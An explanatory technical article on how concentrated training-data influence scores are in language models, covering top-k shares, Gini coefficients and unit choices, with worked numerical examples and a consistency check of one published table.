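# Measuring how concentrated training-data influence is: top-k shares, Gini coefficients, effective numbers and power-law exponents

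## Influence scores and the question of few or many documents

Training-data attribution traces a model's outputs back to the data it was trained on. For a language model, it gives each training document an influence score, which measures how much that document pushed the model towards or away from a particular piece of text. Researchers use these scores to debug models, choose training data and look for contaminated or poisoned documents, and some hope to use them to pay the people who wrote the documents. The distribution of the scores shows whether the influence comes from a handful of documents or a great many, and several statistics borrowed from economics, ecology and physics can describe that distribution.

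### What an influence score measures

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimate influence scores for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each score is computed for a query, which consists of a prompt and a completion. For example, the prompt might be a user's question and the completion the answer whose origin they want to trace. A document's influence score is the estimated change in the log-probability of the completion, given the prompt, when one copy of the document is added to the training set. To a first approximation, removing a copy changes the log-probability by the same amount in the opposite direction.

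The scores use the natural logarithm, so their unit is the nat. A score of 1 multiplies the probability of the completion by e, about 2.72, a score of −1 divides it by e, and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.105. If the model gives a completion a probability of 1 in 1,000, one more copy of a document with a score of 1 would raise that to about 2.7 in 1,000, and one more copy of a document with a score of 0.1 would raise it to about 1.1 in 1,000.

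In practice, 0.1 is a high score. Grosse and colleagues found few documents that scored above 0.1, and none above 1 for any of the eight queries whose largest scores they plotted. For a query in which an AI assistant declines to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness, the most influential text they found for their largest model was a passage about designing an AI agent's objectives. It scored 0.126, which corresponds to a 13 percent rise in the probability of the assistant's answer.

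Some published scores are normalised, so they are not in plain nats. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide each score by the information content of the completion (minus its log-probability) so that they can compare long answers with short ones. This divides every score for a query by the same number, so it does not change how concentrated the influence is. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, divide each sentence's score by a measure of the size of that sentence's own gradient, to keep sentences with large gradients from dominating. Because this divisor varies from sentence to sentence, the resulting scores can be more or less concentrated than the raw ones, and they can no longer be read in nats.

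### Why researchers estimate the score

The direct way to get the number would be to train the model with and without the document and compare the results. This takes one retraining per document, which is infeasible for a large language model (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026, *Under the Influence*). The comparison would also be noisy, because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary at random, so two training runs on identical data can end in different models. This variation easily hides the effect of one document among millions, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) note in *MAGIC* that no attribution method can explain it by the choice of data.

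Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, replace the retraining with calculus. The calculation begins with the gradient of the completion's log-probability, which is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make the completion likelier. It then takes the gradient of the training loss on the document, which shows how learning from that document moves the parameters. The score is the overlap between the two, corrected for curvature: where the rest of the corpus holds a parameter firmly in place, one extra document moves it less. In symbols,

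change from one added copy ≈ −(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

where N is the number of training documents, f the log-probability of the completion, L the loss on the document, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a model with billions of parameters H is far too large to invert, and much of the research in this field concerns cheaper stand-ins for it. With one of these, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

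The formula assumes that training has reached a unique optimum, but neural network training does not reach one. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the score more modestly, as an approximation of what would happen if the finished model were nudged to fit the document a little better, with a penalty for moving away from where it was. A document could get a low score even if, early in training, it helped form an internal mechanism that later data kept in place. Dai and colleagues also interpret their scores as measures of the trained model's sensitivity, not as predictions of what retraining would do.

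Influence scores still help predict what happens when a model is retrained without certain documents. When Ruis and colleagues removed documents from a fine-tuning set according to their influence and retrained the model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random. But it can be hard to see why a particular text scores high. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia and looked at the ten top-scoring sentences for each fact, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Only 19 percent of these sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, and 66 percent mentioned just one.

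### A list of scores, and why its shape matters

The calculation gives each document one signed score per query. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents of 512 tokens (word pieces) each, for 80 queries per model, and ranked them from most positive to most negative. Concentration is a property of the list of scores for one query and one set of documents, so the same corpus can give a concentrated list for one query and a diffuse list for another.

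Ruis and colleagues describe two extremes. A model might answer a question by retrieving something it learned from a limited set of documents, which would then have large scores while the rest contribute little. Or it might draw on a broad range of documents that are only abstractly related to the question, each adding a small amount. Grosse and colleagues had raised the same issue as a way to distinguish reciting training text from a more general ability. They concluded from the size of their scores that many documents collectively contributed to the outputs they studied, because the completions contained far more than 1 nat of information and no single document supplied as much as 1 nat. This inference is reasonable, but a score measures only the effect of adding one more copy of a document, and another copy of a passage that already appears hundreds of times in the corpus might have little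 effect.

The distinction also matters in practice when a developer wants to rid a model of some trait. If the trait depends on ten documents, people can read them, delete or rewrite them, and train the model again. If it depends on a little evidence in each of a hundred thousand documents, nobody can read them all, and deleting them may remove much else that the model needs.

Influence on grammar seems to be fairly diffuse. Dai and colleagues trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, such as the agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its noun. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly exhibit it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5 percent of the corpus) and retrained. Accuracy on the phenomenon always fell further than it did after removing a matched random group. The median difference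 was about 12 percentage points and the largest was 44. Among the 60,000 top-scoring sentences overall, direct examples made up at most about a third for any phenomenon, and less than a fifth for 14 of the 15. Searching the corpus for the construction itself would therefore have missed most of the influential sentences. The experiment does not establish how few sentences would have been enough, so it is better evidence that influence extends well beyond direct examples than that it depends on all 60,000 sentences.

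Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences in which the two entities of a fact occur together, along with many that mention only one of them. Accuracy on the facts that their Wikipedia corpus supported fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5 percent, even though facts look like a more promising target for editing because particular sentences state them. The drop was small partly because the deletions also removed wrong answers that had been competing with the right ones for other facts.

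The evidence is more limited for broad character traits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines models that become harmful across many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The study identifies documents that strongly activate the internal features behind this behaviour, but states that this does not establish that the documents caused the features. Testing that directly would require filtering out or adding such documents during training, which was beyond the study's budget.

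### Adding scores up

The claim that ten documents hold half of the influence assumes that document scores can be added together. Influence functions allow this because they approximate the model's log-probability as a linear function of document weights, where a document has weight 1 if it is in the training set and 0 if it is not. Under this approximation, removing a group of documents lowers the log-probability by exactly the sum of their scores. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, therefore define a group's influence as the sum of its members' influences. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, stress that this additivity results from the linear approximation. When a model is actually retrained without a group, the effects of removing each document don't generally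 add up, because documents interact.

Near-duplicates are the simplest case. Each may look highly influential by itself, but adding both to the training set does about as much as adding one, so the sum of their scores overstates their combined effect. Measuring influence by removal produces the opposite error. Koh and colleagues describe a cluster of similar examples in which removing any one would hardly change the model, because the others supply the same information, while removing them all would change it a great deal. Each example therefore has a low score, and the sum understates the cluster's effect. Documents can also complement each other. Heo and colleagues prove, for a simple classifier, that two similar examples with different labels help more together than their separate effects would suggest, because they mark out the boundary between the classes.

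How much this matters depends on the group. Koh and colleagues built groups of similar or influential examples, from 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data, and retrained simple classifiers (logistic regression) without them. The summed scores ranked the groups almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but usually understated the size of the effect. Results for neural networks are mixed. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 percent subsets from the fine-tuning data of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. Sums of exactly computed influences predicted the resulting losses with a correlation of 0.97, while the older estimators they tested did no better than guessing. A linear approximation was therefore accurate in this case, but the older estimators estimated its slope poorly. Heo and colleagues ran a harder test, using groups of examples that closely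 resemble each other. The correlation between ordinary summed scores and the effect of retraining ranged from strong to almost zero.

The second kind of group is more relevant to concentration, because the documents at the top of a list tend to be alike. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, also criticize the usual practice of ranking documents and picking the top, because it ignores interactions and over-counts near-duplicates. Heo and colleagues show that this practice can do worse than random selection. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on the 5 percent of a pool of instruction data that had the highest individual scores for a task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 19 percent right, against 47 percent for a model fine-tuned on a random 5 percent. A model fine-tuned on data chosen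 by a rule that discounted overlapping examples got 53 percent.

Redundancy can also make the individual scores less reliable. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a benchmark in which language models learn fictitious facts, so the source of each answer is known. Redundant documents consistently made attribution worse, as did documents that only shared wording with the query.

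A total of influence scores is therefore best read as a sum of separate small effects, each estimated with all the other documents still in the training data. Only retraining without the top documents can show whether deleting them would remove a trait.

### Ten made-up scores

A small example makes the statistics easier to follow. Imagine a corpus of ten documents and a query for which their influence scores are

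40, 20, 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2.

The scores add up to 100, so each is also a percentage of the total. The unit does not affect the concentration. If the scores were in thousandths of a nat, one more copy of the first document would raise the probability of the completion by about 4 percent, and one more copy of all ten would raise it by about 10.5 percent, assuming the documents' effects are additive. If the first two documents were near-duplicates, removing both could lower the completion's log-probability by more than the 60 units that the list implies. All ten scores here are positive, but real lists also contain negative scores, which complicate every total.

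Influence in this corpus is clearly uneven, but it is less obvious whether it comes from few documents or many. Ten scores of 10 would be as diffuse as possible, while one score of 91 and nine scores of 1 would be close to the opposite extreme. Four kinds of statistic measure where a list of scores falls between these extremes.

- The top-k share is the fraction of the total that the k highest-scoring documents hold.
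- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, condenses the whole list into one number, from 0 when all scores are equal to almost 1 when a single document holds everything.
- The effective number of documents is the number of equally influential documents that would be as concentrated as the actual list.
- The power-law exponent describes only the largest scores, by how quickly documents become rarer as the score rises, and a smaller exponent means that very high scores are less rare.

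## Choosing which documents to count and what to divide by

Before computing any of these statistics, a researcher must decide what counts as one document, which documents belong in the list and what total to divide by. A document's share is its score divided by that total, called the influence mass. Adding a high-scoring document to the list therefore lowers every other document's share. Adding one with a score of zero doesn't change the other shares, but it changes how many documents make up the top 10 percent. The mass can be the sum of the positive scores, of the absolute values or of all scores with their signs. These three totals are equal when no score is negative, as in the made-up list.

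### What counts as one document

Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. both scored pieces of text 512 tokens long, or a few hundred words. Ruis et al. chose this length because longer pieces usually span several topics and are hard to interpret. A short web page fits in one piece, while a novel fills a few hundred. If an answer depended on a whole novel, the influence would look spread across many pieces even though it all came from one book.

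If scores are additive, the score of a larger unit is the sum of the scores of its parts. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) inferred individual scores from the simulated effects of training on many subsets of the data. To select fine-tuning examples, they cut long examples into 512-token chunks, scored the chunks and summed the scores for each example. The same sum works for a website or an author. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) instead scores a whole group directly.

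Merging non-negative scores cannot lower the largest share, but it can raise or lower the Gini coefficient. The Gini is twice the area between the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of influence against the cumulative fraction of documents, lowest scores first, and the straight line that equal scores would produce. For the ten made-up scores it is 0.516. If the documents come from five websites that each pair a high score with a low one (40 with 2, 20 with 2, 10 with 3, 8 with 4 and 6 with 5), the site totals are 42, 22, 13, 12 and 11, and the Gini falls to 0.288. If instead the top three documents come from one site and each of the others comes from its own site, the first site holds 70 percent of the influence and the Gini rises to 0.645.

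Influence can therefore be spread across many documents but concentrated in a few sources. Ruis and colleagues counted how many of the top documents for their reasoning questions came from each source dataset. StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, appeared about ten times as often as it would in a random draw from the training data. This count covers only documents near the top of the ranking, so it doesn't give StackExchange's share of the influence mass, but it suggests that a list of sources would look quite different from a list of documents.

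The right unit depends on how someone plans to use the result. A developer who wants to delete or rewrite texts needs influence measured by document, while someone designing a scheme to pay authors needs it measured by author.

### Copies of the same text

Suppose a model has memorised a text that appears 100 times in its training data, and no other document affects the query. Exact copies have the same gradient and therefore the same score, so each copy holds 1 percent of the influence. Every concentration statistic would give the same result for 100 unrelated documents that contributed equally.

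Dagli and colleagues created a situation much like this to study leaked test questions. They copied 22 to 68 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, 100 times each into the fine-tuning data of small models. The models then solved 82 to 90 percent of the copied problems, but only about 10 to 12 percent of unseen problems. For one of these models, they also checked how LoGRA, a gradient-based attribution method, scored the copied text. Across 45 queries about copied problems, the text scored near the very top of the list for 15, near zero for 18 and far below zero for 12. The small effect of one more copy may explain the scores near zero, but it doesn't explain the negative ones.

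Near-duplicates have a similar effect even when researchers measure influence by retraining models. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 formed 100 groups of five whose answers differed by one or two tokens. They defined the influence of one record on another as the average difference in loss on the second record between models trained with the first and models trained without it.

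A unique record lowered the loss on itself by 1.41 on average, about nine times the influence of the next most influential record. For records with near-duplicates, the reduction was only 0.50 and the ratio 1.3. Judging by these lists, influence was more diffuse when a record had near-duplicates, and the models depended much less on any one record. Yet the models memorised such records more strongly. Their answers were reproduced with an average score of 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts, compared with 0.07 for unique records.

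The same pattern occurs without deliberate copying. Meeus and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and looked for images whose top two influences were almost equal. In the clearest case, an image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

One remedy is to group copies and count each group as one text, but the group then needs a score. The sum of the members' scores can overstate their joint effect, as Heo and colleagues point out, or greatly understate it. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) gives a mathematical example in which the probability of a correct answer rises with the number of helpful training points present and levels off near 1. The effect of removing a fixed fraction of the points exceeds the sum of their individual effects by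 a factor that grows exponentially with the number of points. The problem largely disappears if the researcher measures the margin, the quantity underlying the probability, because the margin does not level off. Some of the error therefore comes from the choice of output to measure. Scores based on log-probability can have this error too, because log-probability also levels off as the probability approaches 1.

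Copying every document the same number of times would distort the results less. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists properties that a measure of concentration should have. One of them, "Cloning", is that repeating the entire list leaves the measure unchanged, and the Gini has this property. If every document in the made-up corpus appeared twice with the same score, the Gini would stay at 0.516 and the top 10 percent, now two documents, would still hold 40 percent. The largest single share would halve to 20 percent. But real corpora repeat some texts far more often than others, and uneven copying changes the Gini too.

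### Zeros and the choice of list

A researcher can compute a statistic over every document scored, over those with non-zero scores, or over only the top of the ranking. Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws to the top 500 of about 5 million sequences, but in the same analysis they calculated the share held by the top 1 percent using all the sequences with positive scores. Ruis and colleagues also took percentages of the positively scored documents. If half of the documents scored have positive scores, the top 1 percent of that half is the top 0.5 percent of all documents scored.

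Zeros have an effect that is easy to calculate. Suppose that no score is negative, that a fraction z of the scores is zero, and that the remaining scores have a Gini of g among themselves. The Lorenz curve for the whole list stays at zero until it has passed the zeros. It then traces the curve for the remaining scores, squeezed into a width of 1 − z, so the area beneath it shrinks by the factor 1 − z. The area under any Lorenz curve is half of 1 minus the Gini, which gives

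Gini of the whole list = 1 − (1 − z)(1 − g) = z + (1 − z)g

The Gini of a list therefore can't be lower than the fraction of the list's scores that are zero. *Revisiting "A universal model for the Lorenz curve with novel applications"* (2026) finds the same minimum for a family of Lorenz curves that allow for zeros. Adding ten documents with scores of zero to the made-up corpus would raise the Gini from 0.516 to 0.758, even though the original ten documents' contributions would not change.

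A similar limit applies to the share of the top 10 percent. If more than 10 percent of the scores are non-zero, the top 10 percent of the whole list make up a fraction 0.1/(1 − z) of the non-zero scores. The highest scores always hold at least their proportional part of the total, so the top 10 percent hold at least 0.1/(1 − z) of the influence mass. If 10 percent of the scores or fewer are non-zero, the top 10 percent hold all of it. In the made-up corpus with ten extra zeros, the minimum is 20 percent. The actual share is 60 percent, because the top 10 percent now consists of two documents instead of one.

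The list should include documents with zero influence if the question is how much of the corpus matters for a query, but exclude them if the question is how unequal the contributions are among documents that do contribute. Gradient-based methods rarely produce exact zeros, so "non-zero" has to mean "above some small threshold". Hurley and Rickard warn that the choice of threshold is then crucial, and that a plain count of zeros is useless with noisy data.

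Filtering out top-ranked documents also affects measured concentration. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from just a handful of tokens often seemed irrelevant to the query, so by default they left these out when displaying the most influential text. They did not know whether such sequences were errors of the method or genuine influences. A filter like this can remove the largest scores. Removing the first document from the made-up list reduces the total to 60, and the top document's share falls from 40 percent to 33 percent.

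### Checking a published table

Dagli and colleagues report zeros, Gini coefficients and top-10-percent shares for the same sets of scores, so the two limits can be used to check their figures. They applied STRIDE to four models that they pre-trained on web text, with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and to a model with half a billion parameters that they fine-tuned on four datasets. Three of the datasets, FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu, are collections of instructions with answers, and the fourth, SafeRLHF, contains answers to questions about harmful subjects. The fractions of zeros are high largely because STRIDE penalises non-zero scores.

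| Model or fine-tuning data | Documents in the pool | Non-zero scores (median query) | Fraction of zeros (lowest possible Gini) | Reported Gini | Lowest possible top-10% share | Reported top-10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 286M, pre-training | over 1 million | 54 | 1.0000 | 0.9883 | 100% | 100% |
| 537M, pre-training | over 1 million | 53 | 1.0000 | 0.9946 | 100% | 100% |
| 897M, pre-training | over 1 million | 56 | 1.0000 | 0.9969 | 100% | 100% |
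| 1.38B, pre-training | over 1 million | 56 | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 100% | 100% |
| FLAN | 100,000 | 32,873 | 0.6653 | 0.7964 | 30% | 82% |
| Alpaca | 51,760 | 16,732 | 0.6768 | 0.8895 | 31% | 90% |
| Tulu | 100,000 | 36,014 | 0.6005 | 0.7825 | 25% | 80% |
| SafeRLHF | 251,963 | 80,672 | 0.6798 | 0.1184 | 31% | 18% |

The SafeRLHF row breaks both limits. With 68 percent zeros, the Gini of the whole list must be at least 0.68 and the top 10 percent must hold at least 31 percent of the total. The reported values are 0.118 and 18 percent, so the three columns cannot all describe the same list.

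The zeros seem to be counted over the full pool, because 80,672 non-zero scores out of 251,963 is 32 percent. Negative scores cannot explain the mismatch, because Dagli and colleagues define the Gini and the top-10-percent share using absolute values. Averaging over queries cannot explain it either. If the Gini is at least as high as the fraction of zeros for every query, then the average Gini is at least as high as the average fraction of zeros. The limit on the top-10-percent share also holds for the averages when the average fraction of zeros is below 80 percent.

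The Gini and the top-10-percent share for SafeRLHF may cover only the non-zero scores. If so, the Gini for the full list would be about 0.72, and its top 10 percent would hold between 37 and 43 percent of the influence. But the paper defines all three measures on the same list of scores, so this explanation is a guess. Until the discrepancy is explained, the Gini of 0.118 is not good evidence that influence in SafeRLHF is spread evenly over the whole dataset.

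The pre-training rows also break the limit on the Gini, though by much less. A fraction of zeros that rounds to 1.0000 is at least 0.99995, and the Gini should be at least as high. With 54 non-zero scores, a Gini of 0.9883 is possible only if the list has about 4,600 documents or fewer, far below the size of the pool. The discrepancy hardly changes the interpretation, because either figure means almost all documents scored zero. The rows for FLAN, Alpaca and Tulu satisfy both limits.

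### One query or many

A study of a character trait or a skill such as arithmetic usually involves many queries. The researcher can measure concentration for each query and take the average, or combine the scores into one list and measure its concentration. The two procedures can give very different results.

Converting each query's influence scores into shares and averaging them across queries can make concentrated influence look spread out. If one query depends entirely on document A and another entirely on document B, each query's influence is as concentrated as possible, but A and B each hold 50 percent of the averaged list. With 100 such queries, each depending on a different document, the averaged list would consist of 100 equal shares, even though each answer came from one document.

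Averaging shares in this way can never make a list more concentrated than the average query. The sum of squared shares shows why. This sum is 1 when one document holds everything, and it falls as the influence spreads out. Because squaring is a convex operation, the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. If pᵢ is document i's share for a query, then

Σᵢ (average of pᵢ)² ≤ average of (Σᵢ pᵢ²)

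where the averages run over queries. The two sides are equal only if every document has the same share for every query. Otherwise the gap between them is the variance of each document's share across queries, added up over all documents. The Gini and the top-k share obey the same rule. If a second query gave the ten made-up documents the same scores in reverse order, each query would have a Gini of 0.516 and a largest share of 40 percent, while the combined list would have a Gini of 0.288 and a largest share of 21 percent.

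This matters when comparing different kinds of queries. Ruis and colleagues found that documents tended to have similar scores for different reasoning questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, but mostly not for different factual questions. Because the factual questions are about different things, combining 40 of them would tend to make influence look more diffuse than combining 40 slope questions, even if influence were equally concentrated for the individual questions in both sets.

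Combining scores without first converting them to shares follows no such rule, because queries with larger totals count for more. Suppose one query gives a single document a score of 100, while another gives 100 other documents scores of 0.01 each. In the combined list, the first query's document holds 99 percent of the influence, and the second query's documents share the remaining 1 percent. The normalisation that Ruis and colleagues use does not prevent this, because totals can still differ between queries, and they were higher for most factual questions than for reasoning questions.

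When selecting fine-tuning data, Dagli and colleagues combined queries by giving each example the best rank it reached for any of them, so that an example that mattered a great deal for one query could be selected. This suits data selection, but it produces only a ranking, with no influence mass from which to calculate shares.

A combined list of averaged shares is still useful for questions about all the queries together. For example, a developer who wants to remove a trait that appears in answers to 100 different prompts needs to know how many documents matter across all of them. Finding out whether a typical answer depends on few or many documents requires measuring concentration for each query separately.

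## Top-k shares and the Gini coefficient

The top-k share and the Gini coefficient are both computed by sorting a list of scores and adding them up. Both require nonnegative scores, so researchers who apply them to influence scores either discard the negative ones or take absolute values.

### From a ranked list to a curve

To find a top-k share, a researcher sorts the scores from highest to lowest, adds up the first k and divides by the influence mass. If s₁ is the highest score, s₂ the second highest and M the mass, then

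top-k share = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / M

In the made-up corpus, the top document holds 40/100, or 40 percent, of the total influence, and the top three hold (40 + 20 + 10)/100, or 70 percent.

The Lorenz curve, named after the American economist Max Otto Lorenz, contains the same sums taken from the other end of the list. Van Elst (2015), in *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics*, explains how to read a point on it. If the curve passes through (0.7, 0.3), the 70 percent of documents with the lowest scores hold 30 percent of the total. The remaining 30 percent of documents must hold the other 70 percent. If L(x) is the height of the curve at x and n is the number of documents, then

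top-k share = 1 − L(1 − k/n)

For the ten made-up scores, the two sets of sums are:

| k | Score of document k | Top-k share | Share of the other 10 − k documents (Lorenz curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | 78% | 22% |
| 5 | 6 | 84% | 16% |
| 6 | 5 | 89% | 11% |
| 7 | 4 | 93% | 7% |
| 8 | 3 | 96% | 4% |
| 9 | 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 0% |

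If one document had all the influence, the curve would stay at zero for the first nine documents and then rise to 1, whereas equal scores would produce a diagonal line.

The procedure works for any non-negative scores. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) applies it to the disagreement between a base model and a reasoning model on each token of a response. The paper computes a Gini coefficient for each response and averages them, which corresponds to measuring influence one query at a time.

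### Calculating the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient, named after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, is twice the area between this curve and the diagonal, but nobody needs to draw the curve to find it. Inoua (2021), in *Beware the Gini Index!*, gives a formula for scores sorted from lowest to highest:

G = 2 Σ i·xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The formula multiplies each score by its rank, from 1 for the lowest score (x₁) to n for the highest (xₙ). For the made-up scores, these products sum to 1×2 + 2×2 + 3×3 + 4×4 + 5×5 + 6×6 + 7×8 + 8×10 + 9×20 + 10×40 = 808. The Gini is therefore 1,616/1,000 − 1.1 = 0.516.

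The Gini coefficient is also half the average difference between the scores of two randomly drawn documents, divided by the mean score. Here, the scores of two documents drawn with replacement differ by 10.32 on average and the mean score is 10, so the Gini is 10.32 / (2 × 10) = 0.516.

The Gini coefficient is also twice the average amount by which the top-k shares exceed their values under equal scores. If the ten scores were equal, the top document would hold 10 percent, so its actual share of 40 percent is an excess of 30 percentage points. The excess is 40 points for the top two documents, also 40 for the top three, and falls to zero for all ten. The average excess is 25.8 points, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.516 when doubled. Every value of k counts equally in this average, so in a list of 5 million documents, the top-k shares for the first 500 values of k make up only one ten-thousandth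 of the terms.

The Gini depends on the fraction of documents that hold the influence, not their number. If D documents out of n share all the influence equally and the rest have none, the Gini is 1 − D/n. In a corpus of 5 million documents, even a Gini of 0.99 could mean that 50,000 documents contribute equally.

### Very large scores

The Gini also responds weakly to the very largest scores. Inoua shows this with an exponential and a Pareto distribution that have the same Gini. In a Pareto distribution, the simplest kind of power law, the fraction of scores above x falls only as x^(−α), so very high scores are much more common than in an exponential distribution, where they are extremely rare. The Gini of a Pareto distribution is 1/(2α − 1) when α is above 1, so α = 1.5 gives 0.5, the same as for every exponential distribution that starts at zero.

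Yet the highest scores in the two distributions are very different. Among 5 million scores, the highest would typically be about 15 times the average in the exponential case and about 10,000 times in the Pareto case. The top 500 documents would hold about 0.1 percent of the influence in the first case and about 4.6 percent in the second.

The Gini coefficient weights each document's score by its rank. If a share δ of the influence moves from one document to another r places higher without changing the order of the documents, the Gini rises by 2rδ/n. Moving influence between neighbours at the top of a long list therefore has almost no effect. Suppose the top two of 5 million documents hold 25 percent of the influence each, and no other document holds more than 1 percent. If the first held 49 percent and the second 1 percent instead, the largest share would nearly double, but the Gini would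 rise by only about 0.0000001.

Inoua accepts that this insensitivity is useful when a few extreme values may be errors, but considers it misleading for distributions that naturally produce extremes. Both cases can apply to influence scores. Their largest values often follow a power law, but some top-ranked documents look irrelevant to the query and may be ranked highly by mistake.

As an alternative, Inoua proposes dividing the variance of the scores by the average squared score. This ratio is 0.557 for the ten made-up scores. It is 0.5 for an exponential distribution but close to 1 for a large sample from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, so unlike the Gini coefficient, it distinguishes the two. However, one mistaken score can determine the result if it is large enough.

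### Short lists

When one document out of n holds everything, the Gini is (n − 1)/n, not 1. Louail and Barthelemy (2017), in *Headphones on the wire*, had to deal with this limit when they measured how unevenly users of a music-streaming service divided their plays among genres. They consider a list of K items in which one has the value a and all the others have the value 1. Its Gini is

G = (K − 1)/K × (a − 1)/(a − 1 + K)

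As a grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the Gini coefficient approaches (K − 1)/K. For one score of 91 and nine scores of 1, the formula gives 0.9 × 90/100 = 0.81, which is close to the maximum of 0.9 for ten documents.

Louail and Barthelemy divide the Gini by its maximum so that it can reach 1 for a list of any length, and van Elst defines a normalised Gini in the same way. For the made-up scores, this gives 0.516/0.9 = 0.573. The correction helps compare lists of different lengths, such as documents and the much smaller number of websites they come from. Pairing high and low scores on five websites lowered the Gini from 0.516 to 0.288, partly because the maximum for five items is 0.8. The normalised Gini falls from 0.573 to 0.36, so influence still looks considerably more even across websites than across documents.

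The normalised version also has a drawback. Duplicating every document lowers it from 0.573 to 0.543 because the list is now twice as long, while the ordinary Gini stays at 0.516. For lists of thousands of documents or more, the two versions are practically identical.

### Choosing k

A researcher can choose k as a number of documents or as a percentage of the list. A fixed number suits practical questions. If a developer has time to read 100 documents, the top-100 share shows how much of the influence mass those documents would cover. A percentage makes it easier to compare corpora of different sizes, but it can hide how many documents are involved. The top 1 percent is two documents in a corpus of 200 and 50,000 in a corpus of 5 million.

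Giving k both as a count and as a percentage of the training set removes the ambiguity. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) gives both for an experiment with models trained on Project Gutenberg books. The experiment removed the top 20, 50 or 100 training samples for a generated passage (0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 percent of the training set) and measured the model's loss on that passage. In a pool of 5 million documents, 100 would be 0.002 percent.

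The choice of k can also change which attribution method looks better. The same paper compares its own method with GECKO by measuring how much the top k samples affect the likelihood of a generated text. For writing style, the two methods did about equally well at small k, but the paper's method did better as k increased. The paper attributes this to stylistic influence being spread over several samples.

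The same problem arises when comparing two lists by a single top-k share. In a second made-up corpus, five documents have scores of 20 and five have scores of zero. Its largest share is 20 percent, half that of the original corpus, and its top three documents hold 60 percent instead of 70. The original corpus is more concentrated by these two measures but less concentrated by its top-five share, which is 84 percent compared with 100 percent in the second corpus. The Gini coefficients are almost equal, at 0.516 for the original and 0.5 for the second.

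The ranking changes because the two Lorenz curves cross. If one curve lay below the other everywhere, its list would have the higher top-k share for every k and the higher Gini. Publishing the whole curve lets readers check whether the curves cross and calculate the top-k share for any k.

If a study publishes only a few points on the curve, readers can still calculate a lower limit for the Gini by joining the points with straight lines. Van Elst does this with press figures from 2012 on private wealth in Germany. The poorer half of the population held 1 percent of the wealth and the richest tenth held 50 percent, which gives a Gini of 0.64. The straight lines treat everyone within a group as equally rich, so the true value must have been higher.

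### Published figures for language models

Grosse and colleagues published early top-k shares for large language models in 2023. They scored sequences from the pretraining data of a 22-billion-parameter model, discarded the negative scores and calculated the top sequences' share of the remaining influence. The top 1 percent accounted for 12 to 52 percent, depending on the query, so their average score was 12 to 52 times the mean positive score.

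They call this distribution highly sparse but also conclude that many sequences contributed to the outputs. Both descriptions can be true because their scans covered millions of sequences, so 1 percent of a scan is tens of thousands of sequences. If 50,000 sequences held 52 percent of the influence, each would hold about 0.001 percent on average.

An average could still hide a few dominant sequences within the top 1 percent. The absolute scores count against this, since no sequence reached 1 nat for the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted. But those scores came from a different model, with 52 billion parameters, so the two results do not describe the same lists. A top-10 or top-100 share for each query would have shown more directly than a top-1-percent share whether a few sequences dominate.

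A year later, Ruis and colleagues published similar figures for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 80 questions per model, half factual and half requiring reasoning. The top 5 percent of positively scored documents accounted for about 20 percent of the positive influence. If half of their 5 million documents had positive scores, that top 5 percent would be 125,000 documents.

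This one point doesn't determine the rest of the curve, so lists with very different Ginis can match the published figure. The top 5 percent could all have the same score, four times the average, with the other 95 percent equal to each other, which gives a Gini of only 0.15. Or a quarter of the documents could share all the influence equally, which gives a Gini of 0.75.

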